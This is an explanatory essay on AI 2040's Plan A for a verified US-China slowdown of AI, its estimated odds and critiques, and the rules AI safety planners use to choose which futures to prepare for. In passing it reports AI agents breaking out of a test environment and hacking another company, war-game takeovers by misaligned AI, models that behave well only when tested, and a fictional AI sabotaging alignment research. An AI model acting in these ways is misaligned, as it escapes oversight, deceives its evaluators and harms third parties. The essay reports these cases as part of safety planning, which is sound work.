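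Much of the text is still prediction. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says that readers should treat the main policies as recommendations and nearly everything else as a forecast of what would follow from them. Some passages mix the two. In the story, the US government shares the proceeds of AI with its citizens and sends some of the money abroad. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide by a Japanese AI consultant, puts the 2032 payments at $45,000 per American adult and an average of $1,200 for people elsewhere. AI 2040's authors recommend the payments but would like foreigners to get more than $1,200, which is their guess at what the government would do.

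### What has to go right

The story depends on six main conditions.

| Condition | What happens in the story | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US political will | AI dominates the 2028 election, and in 2029 the president proposes a deal | Assumption |
| Chinese agreement | China accepts | Argument |
| Verification technology | A crash programme produces devices that detect forbidden training | Argument that it is feasible, assumption that the US pays for it in time |
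| Control of chips | Inspectors account for nearly all AI chips | Argument |
| A deal that lasts | The agreement survives until 2040 | Argument for the design, assumption that it survives |
| Successful alignment | Researchers learn to make advanced AI trustworthy by about 2040 | Argument for the method, assumption that it works |

Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the ground rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America makes wise choices "by narrative fiat", while other countries follow their own interests and try to cheat when cheating would benefit them. *AI 2040* gives reasons why a deal might become a serious option, such as data centres under construction that by 2028 cost twice the US military budget, but it assumes that the president chooses the deal.

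AI 2040 argues that China would agree because its leaders would also worry about social disruption and losing control of AI, and because China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. It proposes controlling chips because they are hard to hide. Few companies design advanced AI chips, few factories make them, and most existing ones are in enormous data centres. Alexander reports that the team expects to track down 98.5% of existing chips.

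The deal also has to last while the world's computing power keeps growing, which makes a breakdown more dangerous every year. On a podcast from the law and national security publication Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much computing power would make AI research about three times faster. At that rate, if computing power grew a hundredfold under the deal, a renewed race would run nearly ten times as fast. To prevent this, the plan has each country build its new data centres where its rival can easily destroy them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, both countries would lose the data centres they had built since it began.

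The last condition is that alignment gets solved. In the story, governments pause AI progress in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and set huge numbers of these AIs to work on the problem. Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could solve it in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could do so in a few years. If they needed longer, the plan would allow the pause to continue.

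He thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail, once governments have adopted it, is that regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake, especially in the first years. The next most likely is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI.

The story also depends on having enough time. Its deal comes in 2029, a year before companies would otherwise have built superintelligence. But Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that companies will have automated their research before the story's negotiations start.

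### Scenario scrutiny

*AI 2040* tells a story, rather than only listing policies, partly to test its proposal. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes this test, in which someone who favours a policy tries to write a plausible scenario where it makes the world better. At each step they ask what happens next, and whether anyone in the story is ignoring an obvious way to get more of what they want.

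If AI 2027 included a law making AI companies liable for the harm they cause, the leading company would still face the same choice between risking disaster and giving up its lead. The law might be worth having for other reasons.

The test also changed Plan A. The authors wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that could code better than the best humans. They then realized that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification tools, many of which did not exist. So they revised the earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop these tools, and changed what they wanted governments to do now.

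This example shows a weakness of the method as well as its value. An author can usually repair a plot by adding another event that goes right, which makes the story more consistent but adds a condition that somebody has to meet in the real world. Here the condition may not be strictly necessary. Kokotajlo says governments could start the deal without new technology by switching the machines off and sending inspectors to feel that the chips are cold. The chips would then be unable to serve customers while engineers spent perhaps six to 18 months building monitored data centres. The crash programme would make a deal much cheaper, and therefore easier to agree to.

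The AI Futures Project concedes that writing a plan out as a scenario has several drawbacks. A writer can grow surer of a plan after describing it in detail, while still being confused about the parts the story skips. Perhaps the biggest drawback is anchoring on a single path, which may be unlikely even if it is the author's best guess. The group therefore recommends policies that would also work in many other worlds, and writes several scenarios with different starting points. It also says that passing the test isn't enough to justify choosing a plan, though it is reasonable to refuse to consider a plan that has no scenario.

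Kokotajlo regards war games as a harder test, because somebody in the room is trying to make the plan fail. His team has run about 100 exercises, and roughly ten of them start with an informal agreement between the United States and China to something like Plan A. These have gone much better on average, but not always well. In about two of them, governments limited computing power without making research transparent, and made little progress on alignment. A new US administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

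These games are useful evidence about what might go wrong after a deal, but not about how likely a deal is, because they start from the assumption that both governments want one.

### What the authors think the odds are

80,000 Hours' summary of the interview puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. It also gives Kokotajlo's estimate of about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. Together these imply a chance of about 4% (0.05 × 0.85) to 17% (0.20 × 0.85) that Plan A happens and avoids catastrophe.

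Lifland's supplement to AI 2040 compares Plan A with the alternatives. Hamamoto's guide reproduces its figures, including the range of odds that five of the authors gave each plan. The last two columns are Lifland's own estimates of what would happen if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029.

| Plan | What the United States does | Chance it happens | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future |
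|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to slow down | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and uses the time for safety | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+ | Regulates its own companies, without sabotage | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D | Races at close to full speed | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

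Lifland puts the risk of AI takeover under Plan A at 28%, nearly twice Kokotajlo's 15% for catastrophe. He says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

The 15% risk of catastrophe looks low beside another of the authors' estimates. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they give the deal roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The two figures are consistent only if fewer than a third of those failures end in catastrophe, or if the 15% covers only deals that hold. Yet a collapse could restart the race, and Lifland thinks racing would probably end in takeover. Kokotajlo answers that even a failed deal would leave the world no worse off than no deal, because scientists would have learned more about alignment in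 the meantime.

The 4–17% is not the total chance of a good future, because the other plans can also turn out well. A rough estimate of each plan's contribution is the midpoint of its probability range multiplied by Lifland's chance of avoiding takeover under that plan. Plan A contributes 6.5 percentage points and Plan D contributes 9.4, even though Plan D is the most dangerous. Together, the five plans give about a 35% chance of avoiding takeover. The same calculation for a great future gives about 18%, with just under four points from Plan A. As in the example tree, most of the chance of a good outcome is on other branches. None of the authors has endorsed these totals, which combine five people's odds with one person's outcome estimates and leave out the roughly 10% of probability that the midpoints assign to no plan in the table.

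A plan with a low probability can still be worth working on, depending on how much good it would do and how far that work could raise its chances. On Lifland's numbers, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A would raise the chance of avoiding takeover by 0.47 percentage points, while moving it from Plan D to domestic regulation (Plan C+) would raise it by 0.20. A campaign for domestic regulation would therefore do more good than one for Plan A if it could shift at least two and a half times as much probability, which seems quite possible. These comparisons assume that the plans themselves cause the differences, but a government capable of carrying out Plan A might handle AI better than average whatever plan it chose.

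### Is the politics realistic?

Friedman mainly objects that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy can't assume the political change the policy needs. He thinks AI 2040 confuses a shared interest with a bargain both sides would accept. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions most likely to make the deal unacceptable in Washington. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment.

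Friedman also thinks AI 2040 gives the United States and China each other's strengths. In the scenario, the American government can suddenly direct private companies as China's can, although Congress, the courts and the states could all get in the way. China becomes as open to outside auditors as an American company. Canada and Mongolia agree to host data centres that may one day be attacked. He would prefer to start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines and limited inspections, and treat Plan A as a distant possible end point.

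Kokotajlo answers parts of this. He says that the United States would keep its lead in computing power throughout, and that China is probably getting the algorithms anyway because American companies have poor security. He also argues that people in Washington are good judges of what is feasible today but poor judges of what will be feasible after AI has transformed the economy. But he considers a major deal with China, a serious slowdown by the companies and full transparency about research all improbable, with transparency probably the least likely.

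He also now wishes the story had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then asking China to do the same. He thinks China would take the offer more seriously, and some protection would already exist if AI advanced faster than expected. This order is somewhat closer to Friedman's gradual approach.

It seems fair for a recommendation to the US government to assume that the government follows it, at least at first, but this is harder to accept over a decade. A deal made in 2029 would have to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and the president who made it could not make the next one keep it. This problem arose in the war games in which a new administration lifted the limits.

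A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks AI 2040 is missing a branch. If politicians came to believe that AI was this dangerous and AI companies this powerful, the government might take over the companies. The reader doubts that a deal with China could coexist with private ownership of superintelligence.

### Hidden chips and better algorithms

AI 2040 assumes there will be cheating and tries to keep the cheater from benefiting. Alexander describes a worst case in which China hides 1.5% of the chips and uses them to build a dangerous military AI. The team calculates that this would take more than a decade, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish within about that time.

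Another reader comment on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes the scenario's estimate that a covert project has less than a 10% chance of victory and so would not be worth attempting. The reader replies that China might gain from cheating even if the project never succeeded, because the deal would slow America down in the meantime. This is a good objection to the inference, though not to the estimate. A covert project with little chance of winning could still be tempting as insurance against cheating by the other side. In three or four of the team's own games, one or both governments ran a covert project alongside an international agreement. A planner should probably assume that somebody will cheat and ask whether the deal could survive if the cheating were discovered.

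More efficient algorithms could undermine the deal even if nobody hid any chips. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case inspecting giant data centres would achieve little. The commenter wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research, whereas Plan A would make nearly all of it public.

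Others in the discussion replied that Plan A does try to slow the development of new algorithms. Hamamoto explains that it steers progress towards larger training runs instead, because governments can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. One of the authors replied that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI is safe, but was open to stricter rules if governments had the will and could reduce the drawbacks. Another participant objected to the commenter's alternative because, if secret research supervised by both American and Chinese officials produced an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run superintelligence without the other knowing.

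The disagreement depends largely on how much algorithms can improve without enormous amounts of computing power to test them. Alexander accepts that such a deal becomes impossible once somebody can train dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns. He thinks governments have a few decades at most before that happens, but they could have far less if the commenter is right.

### Stopping instead of slowing

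Besides its main story, AI 2040 comes with short scenarios for Plans B, C and D and for Plan S, under which governments halt progress in frontier AI indefinitely. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the authors called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

Kokotajlo prefers Plan A mainly because he doubts that a halt would last. He also worries that a hidden project could eventually overtake countries that had stopped completely, whereas under Plan A they could adjust their own pace to stay ahead of it. A halt would also give up most of the benefits of AI. If he became convinced that governments could maintain a halt for decades, he might switch to something much closer to Plan S.

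Some critics think the extra time would be more valuable than Kokotajlo allows. One suggested using it to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. Kokotajlo's side doubted that this could reach most of the population even within 60 years. Another commenter proposed "Plan A*", which would heavily restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve at whatever pace was still possible. They thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

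### The preconditions in late 2026

By October 2026 none of the story's deadlines had passed, since its first important US law comes in 2027 and its deal in 2029. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. There were some signs of political will afterwards. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had since signed a petition saying governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it.

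According to Lawfare's host, Kokotajlo raised his estimate for Plan A, which he recommends, from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face incident and cut his estimate for Plan D, the race, from 30% to 20%. Most of the probability he took from Plan D therefore went to plans other than Plan A. Hamamoto adds that the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August, and that Kokotajlo testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September.

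The United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI in September. The two governments could use it to discuss a deal, but Plan A requires them to go further than talks, by inspecting each other's data centres and limiting what their own companies build.

The technical preparations were further behind. Friedman reports that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring as either not started or not on track. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to prepare, so a programme that began in early 2027 could finish before the deal in the story. In July, Kokotajlo's list of things for the government to do still included tracking AI chips and either enforcing or repealing US export controls.

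## Which branches AI safety planners work for

The people who would have to carry out something like Plan A don't have enough time and money to prepare equally for every branch. Several have written down rules for choosing where to focus. Some work for the few futures where they think success is possible, and others for the futures that contain most of the danger. Others spread their work across easy and hard cases, or choose branches by date. These rules are all shortcuts for the branch-weight formula (reach probability times tractability times stakes), and they tend to fail when they omit one of its factors.

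### Playing to outs

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (landfish, 2022) takes its rule from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A good player who is far behind works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plays as if one of them were coming, however unlikely that is. The tempting alternative is to limit the damage, which usually only delays defeat.

The post was a reply to Yudkowsky, who thought humanity was very likely doomed and had proposed "dying with dignity" as a motto. He wanted people to raise the log odds of survival, not give up. Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Doubling the odds counts the same whether they start at 1 to 999 or 1 to 1, so people can see themselves making progress even when the situation looks hopeless. In the post, landfish accepts this strategy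 but finds the motto demoralizing.

Log odds may help with motivation, but they are a poor guide to which branch to work on. Doubling the odds adds 0.1 percentage points to a 0.1% chance of survival and 16.7 points to a 50% chance. If a small effort multiplies the odds by the same factor on every branch, the gain from working on a branch is proportional to

P(branch) × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance of success there. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at 50% and close to zero when success is either hopeless or assured. A planner who thinks the likeliest branch is hopeless therefore has a good reason to work on an unlikely one where the chances are about even.

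But this works only if the most likely branch is nearly hopeless. In the example tree, where this kind of project was worth about nine times as much without an agreement, planning for a lasting agreement would be worth more only if the chance of success without one fell from 30% to below about 2.5%. The rule suits someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, but someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% would give up on branches where humanity usually survives.

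Card players also know what is in their deck, whereas one commenter on the post warns that planners don't know all their outs and may ruin some they never noticed by playing to the ones they can think of. Another points out that having misjudged the position is itself a possible out. Suppose a player has a 5% chance of drawing a winning card, and an all-out attack wins only with that card. There is also a 10% chance that the opponent is weaker than they look, in which case patient defence wins 60% of the time. Defending then wins 6% of games and attacking wins 5%, even though the defender isn't counting on any particular card.

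In the comments on the reply, landfish admits to knowing of no outs in AI, and works on things that an out would probably require. The original post likewise says that playing to outs may mean spending most of one's time looking for them. Looking for outs is sensible, but it makes the advice much less distinctive. One sceptic argues that if the advice amounts to learning more about the game, people should drop the slogan.

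One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 does name an out, a sudden rise in political will to slow AI down. The commenter doesn't think that will exists yet, but wants a good plan ready in case it appears. This is a reasonable use of the rule, because governments in a crisis may have no time to write a plan, and preparing one in advance takes little work. MIRI moved in a similar direction in 2024, saying that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. The commenter is much less specific about what a delay would achieve. It would give time for a "miracle", and the commenter's best guess at one is that space aliens arrive and save us.

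Playing to outs also assumes that one person makes all the moves. Another commenter on the original post imagines a hundred people following the rule separately and expects many of them to work against each other. One might help a careful company stay ahead of its rivals while another campaigns to shut that company down. Both plans could be real outs, but pursuing either one makes the other less likely to work.

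### Convenient assumptions

Yudkowsky's main worry was that people facing very bad odds reason that everyone is doomed if an unwelcome fact is true, plan as if it were false, and then do the same with the next unwelcome fact. A commenter on the post about outs recalls him saying that a planner can do this about once before it becomes a bad idea.

If each convenient assumption has a 30% chance of being true, independently of the others, a planner who makes two of them is preparing for 9% of futures, and one who makes five is preparing for 0.24%, or about one in 400. The percentages would be higher if the assumptions shared a cause. Planners may never multiply the probabilities, because they usually add such assumptions months apart and compare each new one with a picture of the world that already contains the others.

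Assumptions like these also make reckless plans seem less harmful than they are. If a planner has dismissed every future except one, the damage a plan would do in the others no longer seems to matter.

According to landfish, a comfortable improbability is different from something that has to work for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and people can reasonably work on one of them even if they doubt that the others will go right.

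This distinction holds if the condition really is necessary. In the example tree, no outcome is good unless alignment succeeds. A diplomat can therefore assume that alignment is solvable, since a treaty would achieve nothing where it isn't. The diplomat can't also assume that a treaty is necessary, because two thirds of the good outcomes happen without one. Planners lose nothing by assuming a condition is met if nobody could bring about a good outcome without it. But if other people's work could still succeed without it, planners who make the assumption ignore futures worth saving.

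The probabilities of independent necessary conditions still multiply. If survival requires five such conditions, each with a 30% chance, then raising one of them to 40% adds only 0.08 percentage points to the chance of survival. The work may be worth doing, because every other project faces the same low odds, but success would remain unlikely.

### Working where the danger is

A planner can also ask which futures contain the most risk. Lifland's estimates for AI 2040 allow a rough answer, because its plans sort futures by how much the US government and AI companies are willing to do about misaligned AI. Plan A is the verified deal with China and Plan D is the race. The table uses the midpoints of AI 2040's ranges for how likely each plan is. The last column shows each plan's share of the benefit from a project that multiplies the odds of avoiding takeover by the same small factor under every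 plan.

| Plan | Chance (midpoint) | Takeover risk | Contribution to total risk | Share of the project's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified deal with China | 9% | 28% | 2.5 points | 9% |
| B: sabotage of Chinese AI | 11.5% | 50% | 5.8 points | 15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 16.5% | 55% | 9.1 points | 21% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | 15% | 60% | 9.0 points | 19% |
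| D: race | 37.5% | 75% | 28.1 points | 36% |

Plan D, the race, accounts for just over half of the total risk because it is both the most likely plan and the most dangerous. Cutting the takeover risk under Plan D by one percentage point would lower the total by 0.375 points, about four times as much as the same cut under Plan A. These figures are rough, so only the large differences between them mean much.

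Plan D's share in the last column is smaller than its 52% share of the risk. Working on a dangerous branch is useful only if the work can reduce the danger. If the risk under Plan D were 99% instead of 75%, Plan D would contribute even more to the total risk, but the same project would achieve far less.

Work for Plan D also has to suit the people who would use it. A company racing at nearly full speed will adopt safety measures that need few resources and are ready to use, and it won't wait a year for a better method. This favours people inside the leading companies, who know what their colleagues would accept, and researchers who can reduce the resources that existing techniques need. Such work may well be neglected, since a company in a race puts most of its staff on other things. Someone good at designing inspection regimes might contribute a great deal under Plan A but almost nothing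 under Plan D.

Planners can also try to prevent the race. On Lifland's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A does as much good as cutting the takeover risk within Plan D from 75% to about 73.7%. A technical researcher may find it easier to reduce the risk within Plan D, while a former diplomat may find it easier to make Plan A more likely.

### A portfolio of difficulties

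Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts futures by how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. In optimistic scenarios, existing techniques such as training models on human feedback are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social disruption. In intermediate scenarios, a catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, people cannot control a system broadly more capable than they are, so they should not build one.

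The company, which makes the Claude models, plans a different role for itself in each case. In an optimistic world, its alignment work would mostly bring the benefits of AI sooner and reduce everyday harms. In an intermediate world, it would find and spread safe ways to train powerful models. In a pessimistic world, it would gather evidence that safety techniques can't work and warn the world's institutions so that they could stop dangerous AI from being built. It gives no probabilities, but it aims its research mainly at the intermediate cases, where it thinks research could make the most difference. This applies the p × (1 − p) reasoning to the difficulty of the problem.

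A portfolio like this is attractive because much of the work is useful whichever scenario turns out to be true. Anthropic wants better techniques for making AI safe and better tests of how safe it is. The tests can confirm that the techniques work or help convince other people that they don't.

Planners have difficulty telling which case is real. Anthropic notes that the most pessimistic worlds might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds very powerful AI. Suppose the three cases start out equally likely, and a new model has a 95% chance of passing its safety tests in the optimistic case, 80% in the intermediate case and 90% in the pessimistic one. The pass rate is high in the pessimistic case because a dangerous model may be clever enough to behave well when tested. If the model passes, the probability of the pessimistic case rises slightly, from 33% to 34%. Anthropic plans to assume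 it may be in a pessimistic world until it has enough evidence to the contrary, but it doesn't say how much would be enough.

Failure is also hard to interpret, because a decade of research without a reliable technique could mean that the problem is unsolvable or that people tried the wrong things. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a later essay from within Anthropic, compares possible levels of difficulty to building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, an open question in mathematics. It argues that researchers still have little evidence to rule out the Apollo level.

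The portfolio also differs from an investor's because work aimed at one scenario can make another worse, which doesn't normally happen when an investor buys shares in different companies. Anthropic builds frontier models because it believes its safety research requires them, but this may speed up the race. The research could therefore make an intermediate world safer while leaving a pessimistic world with less time. Anthropic acknowledges this trade-off and calls its decisions a balancing act. The job it gives itself in pessimistic worlds is also awkward, since a company that makes its money from advanced AI would have to persuade the world to stop building it.

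### The portfolio after 2023

In the same 2023 document, Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy followed that September. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched levels of capability to the safeguards they would require, and included a commitment to pause. This gave Anthropic a way to pause on its own in the pessimistic branch.

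Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with version 3.0 in February, saying it wanted to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, predicts that some people will be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". It adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

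Anthropic has kept and expanded its work on measuring risk. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy*, the company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and outside experts must review its assessments under certain conditions. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, which would need governments to coordinate. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, opens with those recommendations and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

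Stopping in a pessimistic world therefore now depends more on other people, which turns part of a decision node in the scenario tree into a chance node. This may be more realistic, since one company's pause would achieve little if its rivals carried on. But it also means that the plan for the worst case will work only if political events go well.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the August edition of Anthropic's risk report, Zvi approves of the report for estimating both the absolute risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk Anthropic adds given that other developers exist. The two can be very different. If five companies were all going ahead, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe by doing so, each could truthfully say that its own marginal risk was zero, and a company that planned only by marginal risk would never stop first. Zvi also finds it odd that the report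 leaves cyber risks out of its core threat models.

### Choosing by date

Other planners sort futures by when advanced AI arrives. The main argument for focusing on early arrival is that it is neglected, since fewer people will have had time to help. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, adds that the near future is easier to predict, and that people can change course if AI comes later than they prepared for but can't recover the time if it comes sooner. *Timelines to what* compares the choice to fighting a fire, where arriving immediately with a weaker hose is better than arriving too late with a stronger one. By this reasoning, a young person might skip a master's degree.

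Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies many AI safety workers, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. If an additional worker's value is inversely proportional to the number already there, one worker would do roughly two to six times as much good in the 2027 branch as in the 2035 branch. This would outweigh the extra value of averting a takeover in the 2035 branch, which Forethought estimates at 30–50%. The argument is weaker for donors, who can invest their money and let it grow in the meantime. Forethought also expects a shortage of skilled people rather than money if AI comes early, so it thinks experienced researchers should focus on the early dates and funders on somewhat later ones.

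Delaney lists two considerations that seem to pull in opposite directions. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger probably lies in worlds where AI comes unusually early, so planners should go there to fight the fire. If catastrophe is very likely, most of the worlds where humanity survives probably have late AI, so planners should play to their outs there. With invented numbers for two planners, both can be right:

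| | Chance | Catastrophe, according to the optimist | Catastrophe, according to the pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI comes early | 30% | 40% | 99% |
| AI comes late | 70% | 5% | 80% |

On the optimist's numbers, 77% of the danger is in the early worlds, and the formula P(branch) × p × (1 − p) likewise gives those worlds about twice the weight of the late ones. On the pessimist's numbers, 98% of the hope is in the late worlds, and the formula gives them about 38 times the weight of the early ones. People who argue about which dates to work on may therefore really be disagreeing about how dangerous AI is.

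The strongest reason to work on scenarios where advanced AI arrives late is that some plans can't be rushed. Delaney mentions some international agreements, which require many steps in sequence, and movements that grow exponentially and so get most of their results near the end. Forethought's examples are reaching out to students, building a safety community in China and supporting candidates for minor political offices who may one day hold important ones.

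Suppose advanced AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived already. A plan that takes one year has a 90% chance of being finished in time, and a plan that takes ten years has a 35% chance. The ten-year plan therefore has to be about 2.6 times as valuable when finished to have the same expected value. A lasting treaty might be that valuable. Delaying either plan by a year reduces its expected value by a tenth, and this includes postponing the ten-year plan in the hope that forecasts will move later.

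Some long research projects could be useful even if people can't finish them. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that capable AI systems could take over research that would need decades of human work. With even an incomplete research agenda to follow, the systems would rely less on their own judgement about what to work on. But someone would still have to check the results, and a misaligned system might sabotage the work, as Agent-4 seems to do in AI 2027.

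Delaney finds the case for early dates a bit stronger and suggests planning for about the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. But Delaney would have people in AI companies and key government jobs plan for very early dates, and high-school students for later ones, even if they all agree about when AI will arrive. Most of the attention to early dates would then come from people who can act on them, and nobody would need to plan for a balanced mix of dates alone.

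The best AI arrival date to plan for also depends on whether the work aims to prevent AI takeover or to improve a future without one. Forethought thinks work on improving that future has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away, because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover and so to have a future worth improving. If AI arrives within a few years, that work will probably have had too little time.

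### How far to bend the mainline

A planner can start with a proposal and ask which futures it would help in. The AI Futures Project suggests adding the proposal to one's default picture of the future and seeing what changes. A modest policy may change nothing, as with the liability law that left the leading company in AI 2027 facing the same choice. The project doesn't think this rules the policy out. It suggests that the planner then imagine a scenario where the policy does make a difference, and ask how likely that scenario is and how far they had to twist the mainline "into a pretzel" to get there.

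Writing down the conditions a plan depends on is a good way to expose convenient assumptions. If a liability law helps only when Congress passes it in time, the courts can still enforce it, and misuse is the main danger, the planner can estimate the probability of each condition given the earlier ones, then multiply to get the probability that all three hold. This also helps when people disagree, because someone who already thinks misuse is the main danger may not have to depart from their own mainline scenario.

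Distance from the mainline can be a misleading guide to how likely a policy is to help, however, because the mainline is itself improbable. The invented story of ten steps, each 80% likely, had a probability of only 10.7%. Suppose one policy helps if any of three particular steps goes differently, and another helps only if all three do. Neither helps on the mainline, but the first helps in 49% of futures and the second in 0.8%. A planner who writes a single story for each policy will see that the second requires a larger departure from the mainline, but not that it is about 60 times less likely to help. Estimating that difference requires adding up the probabilities of all the futures in which each policy would help, including those that look nothing like the original story.
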